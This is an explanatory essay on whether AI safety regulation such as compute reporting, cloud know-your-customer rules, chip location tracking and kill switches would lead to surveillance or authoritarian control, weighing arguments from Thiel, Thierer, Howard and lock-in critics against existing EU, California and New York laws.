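# Would AI Safety Lead to Authoritarian Control? Surveillance, Chip Tracking and Civil Liberties

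## What critics allege and why AI chips are at the centre

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. People who take the worst of these dangers seriously often ask governments to make developers report what they are building, to limit the largest projects, or to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Critics say such policies would require or excuse mass surveillance, tracking devices in computer chips and eventually a world government. Most of the concrete proposals work through the specialised chips that AI runs on, so much of the dispute about liberty is about those chips.

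Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, took a series of lectures on the Antichrist to Nashville in autumn 2026. He presents efforts to rein in AI as a path to centralised control and a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026), which draws on recordings that Politico obtained.

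### Motive, entailment and consequence

Critics often treat three separate claims as one. The motive claim is that safety advocates want authoritarian control. The entailment claim is that their premises commit them to it, even if they don't want it. The consequence claim is that their measures would produce it, regardless of intent. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

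*AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, from the opinion newsletter Dossier, makes the claim about motive plainly. It sorts "doomers" into Bay Area effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and companies such as the AI developer Anthropic, and argues that both want people like themselves installed as "permanent gatekeepers". It also grants that most of them sincerely believe in the danger, which weakens the argument, because that belief would explain their proposals without any appetite for power. Better evidence would be whether advocates' proposals bind their own firms and friends as tightly as their rivals, who would hold the new powers, and whether advocates support rules that cost them money. Opponents of regulation face similar suspicion about their motives. Tuddenham notes the complaint that Thiel's Antichrist looks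 a lot like the people who want to regulate Thiel's businesses. Even a proven motive would not settle whether a proposal is harmful, since a power-hungry person can propose a harmless reporting rule and an honest person can propose a very harmful one.

Thiel himself comes closer to arguing that AI safety logically requires authoritarian control. *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, a hostile account in The UnPopulist, reports that in his 2025 lectures he cast the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as servants of the Antichrist, and treated the question of a single world state as a choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. Theology aside, he seems to be arguing that if anyone anywhere could build a technology that ends the world, only an authority that reaches everyone everywhere could prevent it. Whether that is true depends on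 how many people could build such a system, how much equipment they would need, and whether some arrangement short of total surveillance would be enough to stop them, not on how safety advocates feel about tyranny. Finding one such arrangement would refute the claim, while good evidence that the necessary equipment will soon fit in a spare bedroom would greatly strengthen it.

The claim that AI safety rules could lead to authoritarian control has support from inside the field. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, argues at length for compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips and data centres it depends on. The paper also calls compute governance a "double-edged sword" that governments could use to infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian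 regimes. The strength of the claim depends mostly on details: the size thresholds and exemptions in a rule, who can change them later, what the hardware can technically disclose, and how often officials have used comparable powers beyond their original purpose, which is known as function creep.

### Training, inference and the counting of compute

Developers train an AI model by running enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a network of simple processing units and adjusting the strength of the connections between them, called the model's "weights", until its outputs improve. Inference is running the finished model, such as when a chatbot answers a question. Both training and inference use computing power, or "compute". AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, are processors built for the calculations that AI needs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a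 survey of the science by more than 100 experts, the first and most compute-intensive phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, puts extra duties on the developers of models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the peak speed of an H100, would need more than 300 years to reach that threshold, so nobody could reach it by accident on an office computer. Ten thousand such chips, sharing the work perfectly, would need less than twelve days. Real training runs take longer because chips lose much of their speed waiting for data.

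Running a trained model, known as inference, can take far fewer chips than training it. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one running copy of a large model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, although serving the public takes thousands. Models can also spread beyond their developers' control. Anyone with enough hardware can run or alter an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, and thieves can take the weights of a private one. Sastry and colleagues give this as their main reason for not relying on rules about use alone. Once a dangerous model exists, finding every copy is nearly impossible, and the training run is the last stage that is large and hard to hide.

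### Why regulators look to chips

Besides chips, an AI developer needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are hard to restrict because they are so easy to copy. The United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. People are even harder to regulate because the law protects privacy and the freedoms of thought and association, and Sastry and colleagues think it is right to do so. Regulating chips is therefore appealing partly because a government that watches machines has less need to watch researchers. Critics rarely mention this advantage, which counts in the proposals' favour as long as the machines are few and large.

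Four properties make chips a practical point of control. They are physical, and large clusters of them are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, and the biggest data centres cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars. An owner can exclude others from using them, since a chip running one person's calculation is not available for another's. Officials can count them and measure their speed. Very few firms make them. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre AI processors, Taiwan's TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, built the lithography machines on which TSMC relied. Those market figures date from 2020 to 2023 and will have changed since, but this general concentration is why a rule that binds a handful of companies can affect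 AI development across the world.

None of the four is permanent or complete. Satellites can find a data centre without revealing what it is computing, and most large data centres do ordinary work unrelated to AI. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with fewer operations each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds two further trends that reduce dependence on giant centralised clusters: techniques that spread one training run over many sites, and "distillation", in which a developer trains a small model cheaply on the outputs of a large one. These trends make chip regulation harder to defend on civil-liberties grounds, because a regulator who wanted to keep the same control over AI would have to cover smaller and smaller machines.

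### The possible measures, from least to most intrusive

People who warn of "chip tracking" or "AI surveillance" may mean any of six different measures. These differ in how much an authority learns about a user and whether the authority can stop anything.

1. Reporting large training runs. The authority learns that somebody is training a model above a set size, and who it is. Above the European threshold, developers must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. An American executive order of October 2023 obliged developers to notify the government before the largest runs and to share the results of safety tests, until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. All of this rests on figures that the developers supply themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an engineering review of 20 mechanisms, found that no jurisdiction had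 an independent technical way to check them.

2. Identifying cloud customers. The authority learns who is behind a large job on rented chips, which is how most AI development happens. Banks already work under such know-your-customer rules, and the 2023 order extended the idea to foreign customers of American cloud companies. A customer can split a job among several providers, so the rule works well only if providers compare records, and that would be a further intrusion.

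3. Verifying a chip's location. The authority learns where a chip is, and so whether it has left the country that its buyer declared, but not what it is computing. In the version that Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes, a server at a known place sends a signal and the chip returns a cryptographically signed proof of its identity, or attestation; the delay puts a ceiling on how far away the chip can be.

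4. Monitoring workloads. The authority learns what kind of job a chip is doing, for example training a model as opposed to simulating the weather. Software that looks only at outward signs such as power draw and network traffic has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, Ansari reports, but only where the operators cooperated. Nobody has tested it systematically against people who disguise their work. Sastry and colleagues warn that a crude version of workload monitoring could be disastrous for privacy and human rights.

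5. Disabling a chip remotely. The authority can halt a calculation, which none of the measures above allows it to do directly. One design gives each chip a digital licence that a regulator renews from time to time; when the licence lapses, the chip slows down or stops. This is the "kill switch" of the public debate. Sastry and colleagues would consider it, if at all, only where the expected harm is extremely high, partly because an intruder who captured the switch could turn off other people's computers.

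6. Restricting research. The authority can stop people from pursuing or publishing certain work, chiefly methods that would let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. The motive follows from the weakness of chip controls: if algorithms keep improving, a limit on hardware buys less safety every year. It comes last in this order because it reaches what people may investigate and tell one another, which the focus on hardware was supposed to leave alone.

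The order is rough, because a measure's scope matters as much as its type. A reporting duty that covered every laptop would intrude on far more people than an off switch in a dozen industrial data centres, so Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding consumer hardware and small-scale computing from any scheme.

The measures are also at very different stages of development. Governments have already passed laws requiring reporting, and cloud companies hold most of the necessary data in their billing records. For controls inside the chip itself, Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take about four more years. Critics of reporting thresholds are therefore objecting to existing law, but kill switches are so far found only in proposals and research papers.

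### The main camps

Opponents of safety regulation, including Thiel, argue that the state power it creates is more dangerous than the AI it is meant to restrain. Advocates of limited oversight want duties such as reporting and testing to apply only to the few developers at the frontier. Advocates of a worldwide halt, the best known of whom is Yudkowsky, want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. They need the strongest measures because a halt fails if even one large project escapes it.

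Export-control hawks, who want to keep advanced chips out of China, brought location tracking close to becoming American law in 2026 through the Chip Security Act. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that the bill would make the Commerce Department require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders had by then agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, but Congress had not yet passed it. The bill has backers in both parties, and The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes it as a measure against smuggling. The version that a House committee approved by 42 votes to 0 in March did not require chipmakers to build in a remote shut-off, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에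 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The bill is therefore poor evidence about what AI safety advocates want, but it is better evidence for the consequence claim, since a tracking system created to catch smugglers would still be there when a later government thought of another use for it.

Chipmakers resist mandates that add cost or deter buyers. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and perhaps technically infeasible. Days before Eastland's report, however, Nvidia announced that it would require customers outside the United States who rent out its processors to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show American government auditors where those processors are.

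## The critics' case that safety policy leads to centralised control

Critics who expect AI safety policy to lead to centralised control disagree about most other things, including whether AI is dangerous at all. Their case has at least four versions, and evidence that would refute one would not refute the others. Each version is mostly about what safety policy requires and where it leads, rather than about hidden motives.

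### Fear of catastrophe as a route to a world state

Peter Thiel's version is the best known, but its exact content is the hardest to establish because he delivers most of it off the record. He has set it out publicly in a June 2025 interview with the New York Times and in two essays written with Sam Wolfe for First Things, a conservative religious journal. Recordings of his September 2025 lectures in San Francisco also leaked, as did recordings from Nashville a year later.

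Thiel thinks the Antichrist could be a world government instead of a person. *Peter Thiel in Aspen* (Walters, 2026) describes this government as seizing power by promising to protect humanity from threats such as AI or global warming. Thiel reads "peace and safety" as the Antichrist's slogan. The phrase comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where he warns about people who proclaim it just before destruction arrives. Fortune (2026) reports that in the 2025 recordings, Thiel called the modern Antichrist a "Luddite who wants to stop all science" and gave Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as examples.

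Thiel's July 2026 essay with Wolfe focuses more on how the Antichrist would gain power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay's central figure as a kindly administrator who talks of ethics and global coordination, harmonises regulations across borders, and cites climate change, AI or nuclear war to justify more authority. Thiel and Wolfe take him from a 1900 novella by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist wins the world's affection before its obedience. Popularity is so central to the idea that Thiel ruled out the investor Marc Andreessen because "the Antichrist is popular", according to RELEVANT's *Peter Thiel Has Spent Three Years Lecturing on the Antichrist*. RELEVANT also summarises a critique by David Gibson, a scholar of religion, who argues that Thiel misreads his theological sources, but such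 a mistake would not affect the political argument.

Thiel's argument is roughly that people come to fear a catastrophe no single country can prevent. They demand treaties, common rules and a moratorium, and governments set up offices to enforce them. Someone later takes over those offices and uses them to rule, and the public, having asked for protection, does not resist. The safety advocates in this story are sincere. Lichtenberg, not Thiel, calls them "unwitting infantry", but the phrase fits. The argument is therefore mainly the consequence claim, added to the entailment claim behind Thiel's choice between Antichrist and Armageddon. Thiel is less charitable to politicians and clergy. According to The Insider's *Техномиллиардер Питер Тиль прочитал новые лекции об Антихристе*, in his Nashville lectures of 28 September and 5 October 2026 he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using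 AI's unpopularity to make themselves popular. This is an accusation of opportunism rather than of wanting a dictatorship.

Thiel's evidence is the past half-century. He told the Times columnist Ross Douthat that the entire world had "submitted for 50 years to peace and safetyism", in an exchange that The WinePress' *Palantir's Peter Thiel Takes His Deranged Antichrist Lectures To The Vatican* reprints. One of his examples was the FDA, the American drug regulator. He said other countries defer to its decisions, so a national agency ends up governing medicine nearly everywhere. This is the most useful part of his argument, because it shows how worldwide control could grow without a treaty or a world parliament. But by his own account the FDA has had that reach for decades, and it has not come to govern anything else. Fifty years of safety rules may support the claim that regulation slows technology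 down, but they are poor evidence that it ends in totalitarianism. Thiel's answer, in a debate at Aspen that Walters covered, is that stagnation has itself pushed Western politics towards instability. That may be true, but unstable politics in many countries does not amount to a single world government.

Thiel's argument also depends on how powerful he expects AI to be. In the Times interview he put it at roughly the scale of the internet in the late 1990s. Talking Points Memo's *A Gothic Telling of Peter Thiel’s Rivalry With the Antichrist* (2026), drawing on a friendly account of the Nashville lectures, reports that he doubts AI will do enough to end the stagnation. Someone with such modest expectations will naturally think that controlling AI would do more harm than good, while someone who expects superintelligence could accept everything Thiel believes about how tyrannies arise and still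 choose the controls.

Thiel's objections also leave very little room for any policy. At Aspen he said that Pope Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", because a papal appeal for regulation might sway Americans but not the Chinese, and so would slow only one side of the race. There he was objecting to rules that bind too few countries, whereas in his lectures he objects to rules that bind them all. Both objections could be right about different policies. But someone who rejects national rules as surrender and international rules as tyranny should explain how to handle the danger without either, and Thiel does not deny that there is danger. According to notes from his 2025 lectures quoted by The WinePress, he said that people could destroy themselves with nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

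His own theory also gives no grounds for leaving the strongest country unchecked. He looks to the United States as the *katechon*, a Greek word for the force that holds the Antichrist back. But The UnPopulist quotes him conceding that America is "the natural candidate for katechon and Antichrist", since anything too weak to become a world state is probably too weak to prevent one. By that logic, he should worry as much about a country that won the AI race with no safety rules as he does about a treaty organisation.

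In *A tech-fueled Antichrist would be bad. Obsessing over the Antichrist is worse*, a sceptic at Blaze Media asks why a would-be ruler of the world would halt technology when every new tool adds to his power. In Thiel's story, this ruler rises through technology and then blocks whatever might threaten him. A dictator might well forbid AI to everyone else while building it himself. But then the warning sign would be an exemption for the government's own projects, and advocates who want to stop everyone, including governments, are not asking for one.

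Many people answer Thiel by pointing to Palantir. Talking Points Memo notes that the company's software supports surveillance by police forces and by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, under contracts at every level of American government. Douthat suggested to Thiel that a ruler who used fear of technology to impose order might do it with the tools Thiel was building. Thiel replied, "I obviously don't think that that's what I'm doing." The mismatch between his warning and Palantir's work is a good reason to doubt his consistency, and to discount his word wherever the case rests on his judgement about which powers are dangerous. It does not refute the argument, because whether someone could turn a treaty office into a tyranny depends on the office, not on who raises the question. If anything, effective surveillance software makes the prediction easier to believe, because it would give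 whoever captured the office a means of control.

### Worldwide control as unworkable and dangerous

Thierer (2023) makes a secular case against a global AI regulator. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, he argues that worldwide control of AI would fail and that the attempt would do great damage.

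Thierer first doubts that governments would accept the necessary limits on their own computing power, because in 2023 they were buying more of it. The United States had passed the CHIPS and Science Act to promote advanced computing, and Britain had just announced £900 million for AI research computing and a new supercomputer. He also points to failures of arms control. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and immediately began a huge secret programme. More than 30 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, refused to sign the 1997 treaty against landmines. In early 2023 the UN's nuclear inspectors reported that ten drums holding about 2.5 tons of natural uranium had gone missing in Libya, which Thierer takes as a reason to doubt that the world could keep track of algorithms.

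This is better evidence against controlling code than against controlling data centres. Thierer relies partly on a 2016 article about AI research on consumer hardware at home to show that compute can't be controlled. The largest training runs need far more hardware than that, and a big data centre is much easier to find than a file.

Thierer sees surveillance as the threat to liberty. He mainly criticises Bostrom, who has discussed preventive policing on a global scale as a defence against catastrophic technologies. Thierer points out that the same science produces helpful and harmful robots, so officials could not watch only the harmful work. They would have to follow research in real time and judge every possible use of it. Scientists who feared losing trade secrets or getting into trouble with the monitors would drop useful projects. He expects "highly repressive state controls" on communication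 and movement, and compares the idea to an American plan in the 1990s to put backdoors (ways in that bypass the owner's control) in encrypted systems.

Thierer argues briefly that governments could build the surveillance and still not get the containment. A few states might monitor their own scientists thoroughly while others carried on as before. This explains how the policy could be oppressive even if no government would join an international scheme. The result would be worse than either success or inaction, and it is realistic, since a government needs no treaty to watch its own citizens. Thierer is therefore making the consequence claim, and he grants that the people who want precautions mean well.

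Thierer ends with a parallel from the early Cold War. In 1951 the philosopher Bertrand Russell predicted that human life would end before the century was out unless the world united under "a single government, possessing a monopoly of all the major weapons of war". The world did not unite, and humanity survived. In a summary of his study on the blog Technology Liberation Front, Thierer adds that a world government would have brought "different existential risks" that Russell never seriously considered.

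The parallel works well against anyone who presents world government and extinction as the only two options. Russell was a brilliant man frightened by a real danger, but he was wrong about the remedy. The parallel is a much weaker reason for calm. Surviving the Cold War shows that survival was possible, but it is little evidence of how likely it was. Governments also acted to limit the weapons. They drew up the nuclear non-proliferation treaty in 1968, sent inspectors into nuclear plants, and, on Thierer's figures, cut the world's stock of warheads from more than 63,000 in the 1980s to under 14,000. Thierer reasonably doubts how much credit the treaties deserve, given how expensive bombs are to make. Still, if the Cold War is a guide, it supports limited agreements with inspections, which are far from Russell's world government and also some way from what Thierer prefers.

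Thierer does accept some controls, including narrow export restrictions on hostile states, know-your-customer guidelines, protected channels for whistleblowers, and "soft law", meaning informal norms and professional standards. His argument about repression is therefore directed at one design, a worldwide authority with intrusive powers. A reader could accept that argument and still support a law that makes a handful of companies report their largest training runs. Thierer dislikes most such laws too, but mainly because he thinks they hold back innovation, rather than because he thinks they lead to tyranny.

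### From misuse to the policing of every computer

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, tries to close off that reply. He argues that even rules aimed at a few developers lead, step by step, to the supervision of everybody's machines. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was answering a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*. Its authors, many of whom had connections to OpenAI and Google, wanted safety standards for the most capable models and a regulator or licensing system to enforce them. His reasoning goes like this:

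1. A powerful model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, and nobody can make such a tool proof against misuse.
2. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore keep the model itself out of people's hands and let them use only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT.
3. Anyone with the full model has far more power than people who get only the service. Companies, states and criminals will try to steal a copy or train their own, and Howard put the cost of training one at roughly $100 million, which a great many organisations can afford.
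4. To stop them from training, the government must restrict computing power.
5. The graphics cards in gaming computers can train models too, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, as they have for the scientific projects Folding@Home and SETI@Home.
6. A limit on data centres alone would therefore leak. A government that was serious about it would have to put monitoring into every manufacturer's chips and supervise private citizens' computers.

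For the final step of his argument, Howard quotes Yo Shavit, who co-wrote the white paper. Shavit had written elsewhere that exhaustive enforcement in hardware would require "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which he called highly unacceptable. Howard thinks governments could not avoid it. Yudkowsky had recently proposed airstrikes on unauthorised data centres, and Howard concludes that bombing data centres and watching all computers are the only way to get the compliance that the white paper asks for.

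Howard's argument depends heavily on the word "ensure". If the goal is to guarantee that nobody ever misuses a model, he is probably right that nothing short of total supervision would achieve it, and even that might not. But governments often accept rules that some people break. Speed limits do not stop speeding, and few people conclude that the police must put a camera in every car. A government that wanted to make misuse rarer, or wanted some warning of the next big jump in ability, could accept that a few hobbyists would evade its rules. Howard could reasonably reply that people who fear extinction cannot accept any evasion, since a single uncontrolled project might be enough to cause it. His argument is therefore much stronger against advocates of a complete halt than against advocates of reporting duties. Even against a halt, it works only if pooled home computers could train a frontier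 model. Folding@Home is weak evidence that they could, because its volunteers' machines can work on separate pieces of a problem, while the machines in a training run have to keep exchanging results.

Howard's other argument is about who ends up with power, and it would hold even if gaming computers were useless for training. If regulators license the most capable models and forbid anyone to publish the weights, only a few companies will have the full versions. Their staff can study and modify the weights and use one model to help build a better one. Everyone else, including the governments that should be supervising the companies, has to work through a limited interface. If people got most of their information through one firm's secret model, that firm could shape what they believed. The licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world", and ambitious people would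 try to take control of it. This argument is about consequences and does not assume that anyone starts with bad intentions.

If AI is a significant but ordinary technology, he thinks the proposed rules would be unnecessary and might favour established firms, but "we can live with it". He sees a serious danger only if AI becomes as powerful as safety advocates expect, so they cannot answer him by saying that he underrates AI.

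The same assumption also weakens the case for Howard's alternative. He wants the most powerful models open to everyone because he expects most people to use them to create and protect. Openness has served computer security well, since more people can find and repair flaws. It would help much less against a weapon that is easy to use and very hard to defend against, because one attacker among millions of decent people could be enough. Howard's answer is to protect physical bottlenecks, such as chemical laboratories and benchtop DNA printers, which he considers a smaller and less invasive job than restricting all the world's computers. He may be right about dangers that pass through a laboratory. He also argues that there is time to learn before legislating, and cites a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent, but readers who think the chance is much higher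 have less reason to wait.

Howard's complaint about concentration of power is strongest against licences and bans on open-weight models. It is weaker against a duty to report training runs, which does not take models away from anyone. Howard favours some regulation, including extra rules for high-risk uses, liability for people who cause harm, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also admits that power over AI was already concentrating, because companies such as Google had the data, chips and data centres. Some safety advocates go further, arguing that uncontrolled AI would concentrate power more than their rules would.

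### Control of chips as a route to permanent rule

Some people who accept that AI could cause a catastrophe are more afraid of the policies proposed to prevent it. They object to the common claim that humanity must either race ahead at enormous risk or accept a delay that will hardly matter in the long run. They think the harm from slowing AI down depends on how governments do it.

The most sweeping proposals would put nearly all the world's AI chips under a single system of control. Whoever ran it would hold great power, partly because its methods would have to be severe and partly because every industry and army would want the chips it rationed. Critics argue that chips are harder than uranium to control without severe measures, because they have so many harmless uses. A government that captured the system could deny computing power to its opponents, keep the best AI for itself, and perhaps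 never leave office. People in the field call this danger lock-in, meaning a state of affairs, such as a dictatorship, that nobody can undo.

The officials who design a control system cannot choose who will run it in ten years. Where courts, legislatures and newspapers are losing their ability to restrain governments, abuse becomes more likely, and the ordinary means of taking a power back may be gone by the time anyone wants to use them. A chip authority that seemed tolerable when democracy was secure could become a dangerous tool for a leader who was already dismantling it.

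If controls lower the chance of extinction by *a* and raise the chance of permanent dictatorship by *b*, and such a dictatorship would be *k* times as bad as extinction, then the controls are worth having only if *a* is greater than *k* × *b*, considering those two risks alone. With invented numbers, cutting the risk of extinction from 20 to 10 per cent would justify raising the risk of dictatorship by up to 10 percentage points if the two outcomes were equally bad, and by up to 5 points if dictatorship were twice as bad. People who make the lock-in argument think that *k* might well be above 1, because a permanent tyranny could contain vast suffering and an empty world would contain none. They also suspect that *b* is large. But *b* is a change in risk, so someone who believed that uncontrolled AI was more likely than the controls to lead to dictatorship would make *b* negative, and the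 objection would disappear.

This is the strongest of the four versions. It assumes the danger is real, so a safety advocate cannot answer it by stressing the danger. It makes only the consequence claim, so it does not depend on anyone's motives or on whether surveillance follows logically from the premises. It also does not depend on Howard being right about gaming computers, though if he is, the controls would have to spread much further and *b* would grow.

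Thiel barely distinguishes between proposals, treating treaties, harmonised regulation and a moratorium as parts of the same dangerous structure. Under the lock-in argument, the risk depends on the measure. A duty to report large training runs gives officials little more than some information, so it adds almost nothing to the risk of dictatorship. A body that could switch off chips anywhere in the world might add a great deal. Someone can therefore hold the lock-in view and still support some export controls and know-your-customer rules.

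Nobody has measured *a* or *b*, which is an obvious weakness in the argument. The belief that severe controls are more dangerous than AI is a judgement, and people who think extinction is nearly certain without controls will make the same comparison with their own estimates and favour a halt. The argument also assumes that worldwide control means one controller. Rival governments could instead inspect one another's data centres without giving any central body the power to ration or disable chips, which would leave far less for a would-be dictator to capture. Critics would then have to show that this looser arrangement also leads to lock-in, or that it would work so badly that governments would soon replace it with tighter controls.

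## The case for limited oversight of the largest AI developers

Advocates of limited oversight think governments can learn what they need about dangerous AI without watching the public, because so few organisations can afford to build the most capable models. The 2023 American executive order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues calculated that renting enough chips for a training run of that size would have cost at least $100 million at the time, more than any consumer, start-up or university laboratory would spend. Officials who care only about such projects can deal with a few companies without monitoring anyone else's computers.

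### What each instrument reveals

Reporting duties show a government who is running the largest projects, and know-your-customer rules show it who is renting the chips for them. A safety framework is a document setting out the dangerous abilities a developer will test for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions voluntarily in 2023, and newer laws require large developers to have one. In an outside audit, someone other than the developer tests the model or reads internal records to check whether the company is doing what it claims.

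Regulators don't need a list of chatbot users for this kind of oversight. Audits come closest to a privacy problem, because an auditor checking whether a company's filters stop would-be poisoners may ask to read real conversations. Test prompts, or records with the names removed, would usually be enough, but a legislature would have to write that limit into the rule.

Frameworks and reports have a different weakness, which is that the developer writes them. Chip suppliers are the obvious people to check these documents.

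### Cloud companies as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies that rent out computing power act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government, much as banks do to help prevent money laundering. These companies would have four jobs: protecting models from theft, recording who used how much compute, verifying customers' claims about their work, and in some cases cutting off customers who break the rules. Cloud companies already do much of the first two for commercial reasons.

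The checking would go roughly like this:

1. The provider works out which customers have enough hardware to train a frontier model. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and by the hours of use gives a ceiling on the compute that any one job could have consumed.
2. It establishes who those few customers are, and who ultimately owns them, more thoroughly than it would for an ordinary account.
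3. It asks them what the hardware is for.
4. It compares the answer with outward signs, such as how much power the chips draw and how the machines exchange data.
5. If the two don't match, it asks further questions or refers the case to the regulator.

If a customer says it trained several small models, none big enough to report, the provider can check whether the machines worked in separate groups or together on one job.

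The cloud provider would know the customer's name, address, payment details and internet addresses, and which chips the customer rented and for how long. It could usually tell training from inference. It would not normally see the code, training data or model settings, because cloud companies design their services so that they can't retain or inspect them. So it might conclude that a firm had probably trained one very large model in the spring, without knowing whether the model was learning to write poetry or design viruses. To find out more, it would need the customer's permission, a legal order or special hardware that can prove a fact about a job without revealing the rest.

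Nearly all of this information is already in the provider's billing and maintenance systems. That makes the scheme cheap and limits how much new surveillance it involves, but a promise to keep the data with the company, not the state, is only as reliable as the law protecting it. Heim and his co-authors point out that in 2022 the American government used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. Governments could do that without any AI rule, so the episode is mainly an argument for better limits on access to cloud records. Still, a rule that made providers keep more records for longer would increase the amount of data governments could obtain through such orders.

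Heim and colleagues also acknowledge that classifying jobs produces mistakes. Researchers have reached 95 per cent accuracy in recognising AI jobs, but largely on jobs they ran themselves on a narrow range of hardware. Even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when an error means reporting an innocent firm to a regulator. At that rate, a provider that classified 10,000 jobs would have 500 mistakes to sort out. Looking only at the very largest customers would shrink that number a lot, so there is a practical reason as well as a civil-liberties one to keep the threshold high.

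A developer could try to avoid oversight by splitting one training run across several compute providers. The paper argues that each new generation of models takes about ten times the compute of the last, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. This is a decent argument for models far above the threshold, but it doesn't cover a model slightly above it, whose training a developer could split between two providers.

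The more serious gap is in oversight of the largest developers. Google trains models in its own data centres, and when Heim and his co-authors wrote, OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon, which supplied their chips. A provider that profits from a developer's progress is a poor choice of inspector. Heim's team suggests whistleblower protection, direct inspections and rules to keep the two businesses at arm's length. Without such measures, cloud companies would watch independent newcomers more closely than the large developers the scheme is mostly about, which would worsen the concentration of power that worries Howard.

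Limited oversight also has no natural stopping point. The same paper that starts with billing records later suggests that providers might refuse to run unlicensed models, or shut down an AI system that was behaving like a computer worm. The authors say the American government would need new legal authority for this, and they want an appeals process. But a critic can fairly answer that shutting customers down is a very different power from keeping records, and that anyone who supports record keeping should say whether they eventually want shutdowns too.

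### The American attempt of 2023 to 2025

The 2023 executive order partly followed this approach. Besides reporting their largest training runs, developers had to describe how they protected the model's weights from theft. The order set a much lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because someone might use them to design weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

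In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the separate rule that the order needed for cloud customers. Researchers had recommended identity checks for the few customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The proposal was also meant to carry out a January 2021 order against foreign hackers, so it would have made American providers and their resellers abroad verify the identity of every foreign customer, even those renting a single ordinary server. Critics complained that this would invade privacy and drive business away while doing little to stop the hackers. Heim and his co-authors declined to defend the wider version.

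Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, when the cloud rule was still a proposal. Since then, the debate over foreigners renting American chips has mainly been part of the debate over exports to China.

Officials expanded an identity check meant for catching hackers to include reporting foreigners who train very large AI models, before the check had taken effect. People who worry about function creep would predict this kind of expansion. However, a new president ended the reporting duty in his first days in office, so it was not an irreversible step towards authoritarian control. But an executive order is unusually easy to cancel, and a statute or a treaty with its own staff would be harder to end.

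### What enacted laws require

Existing AI laws are much closer to company regulation than to surveillance. The European Union's AI Act is the oldest of the three compared here. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
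|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of frontier models, with the main duties on large ones | Large developers of frontier models |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million a year for the main duties | Over $500 million a year |
| Main disclosures | Notice to the European Commission, technical documents, serious incidents | Published safety framework, a report with each new model, safety incidents | Published safety framework, safety incidents, a filing with the state |
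| Chip tracking | None | None | None |
| Duty to monitor users for the state | None | None | None |

California's law targets the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish their frameworks and follow them. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and assigns oversight to an office in its financial regulator.

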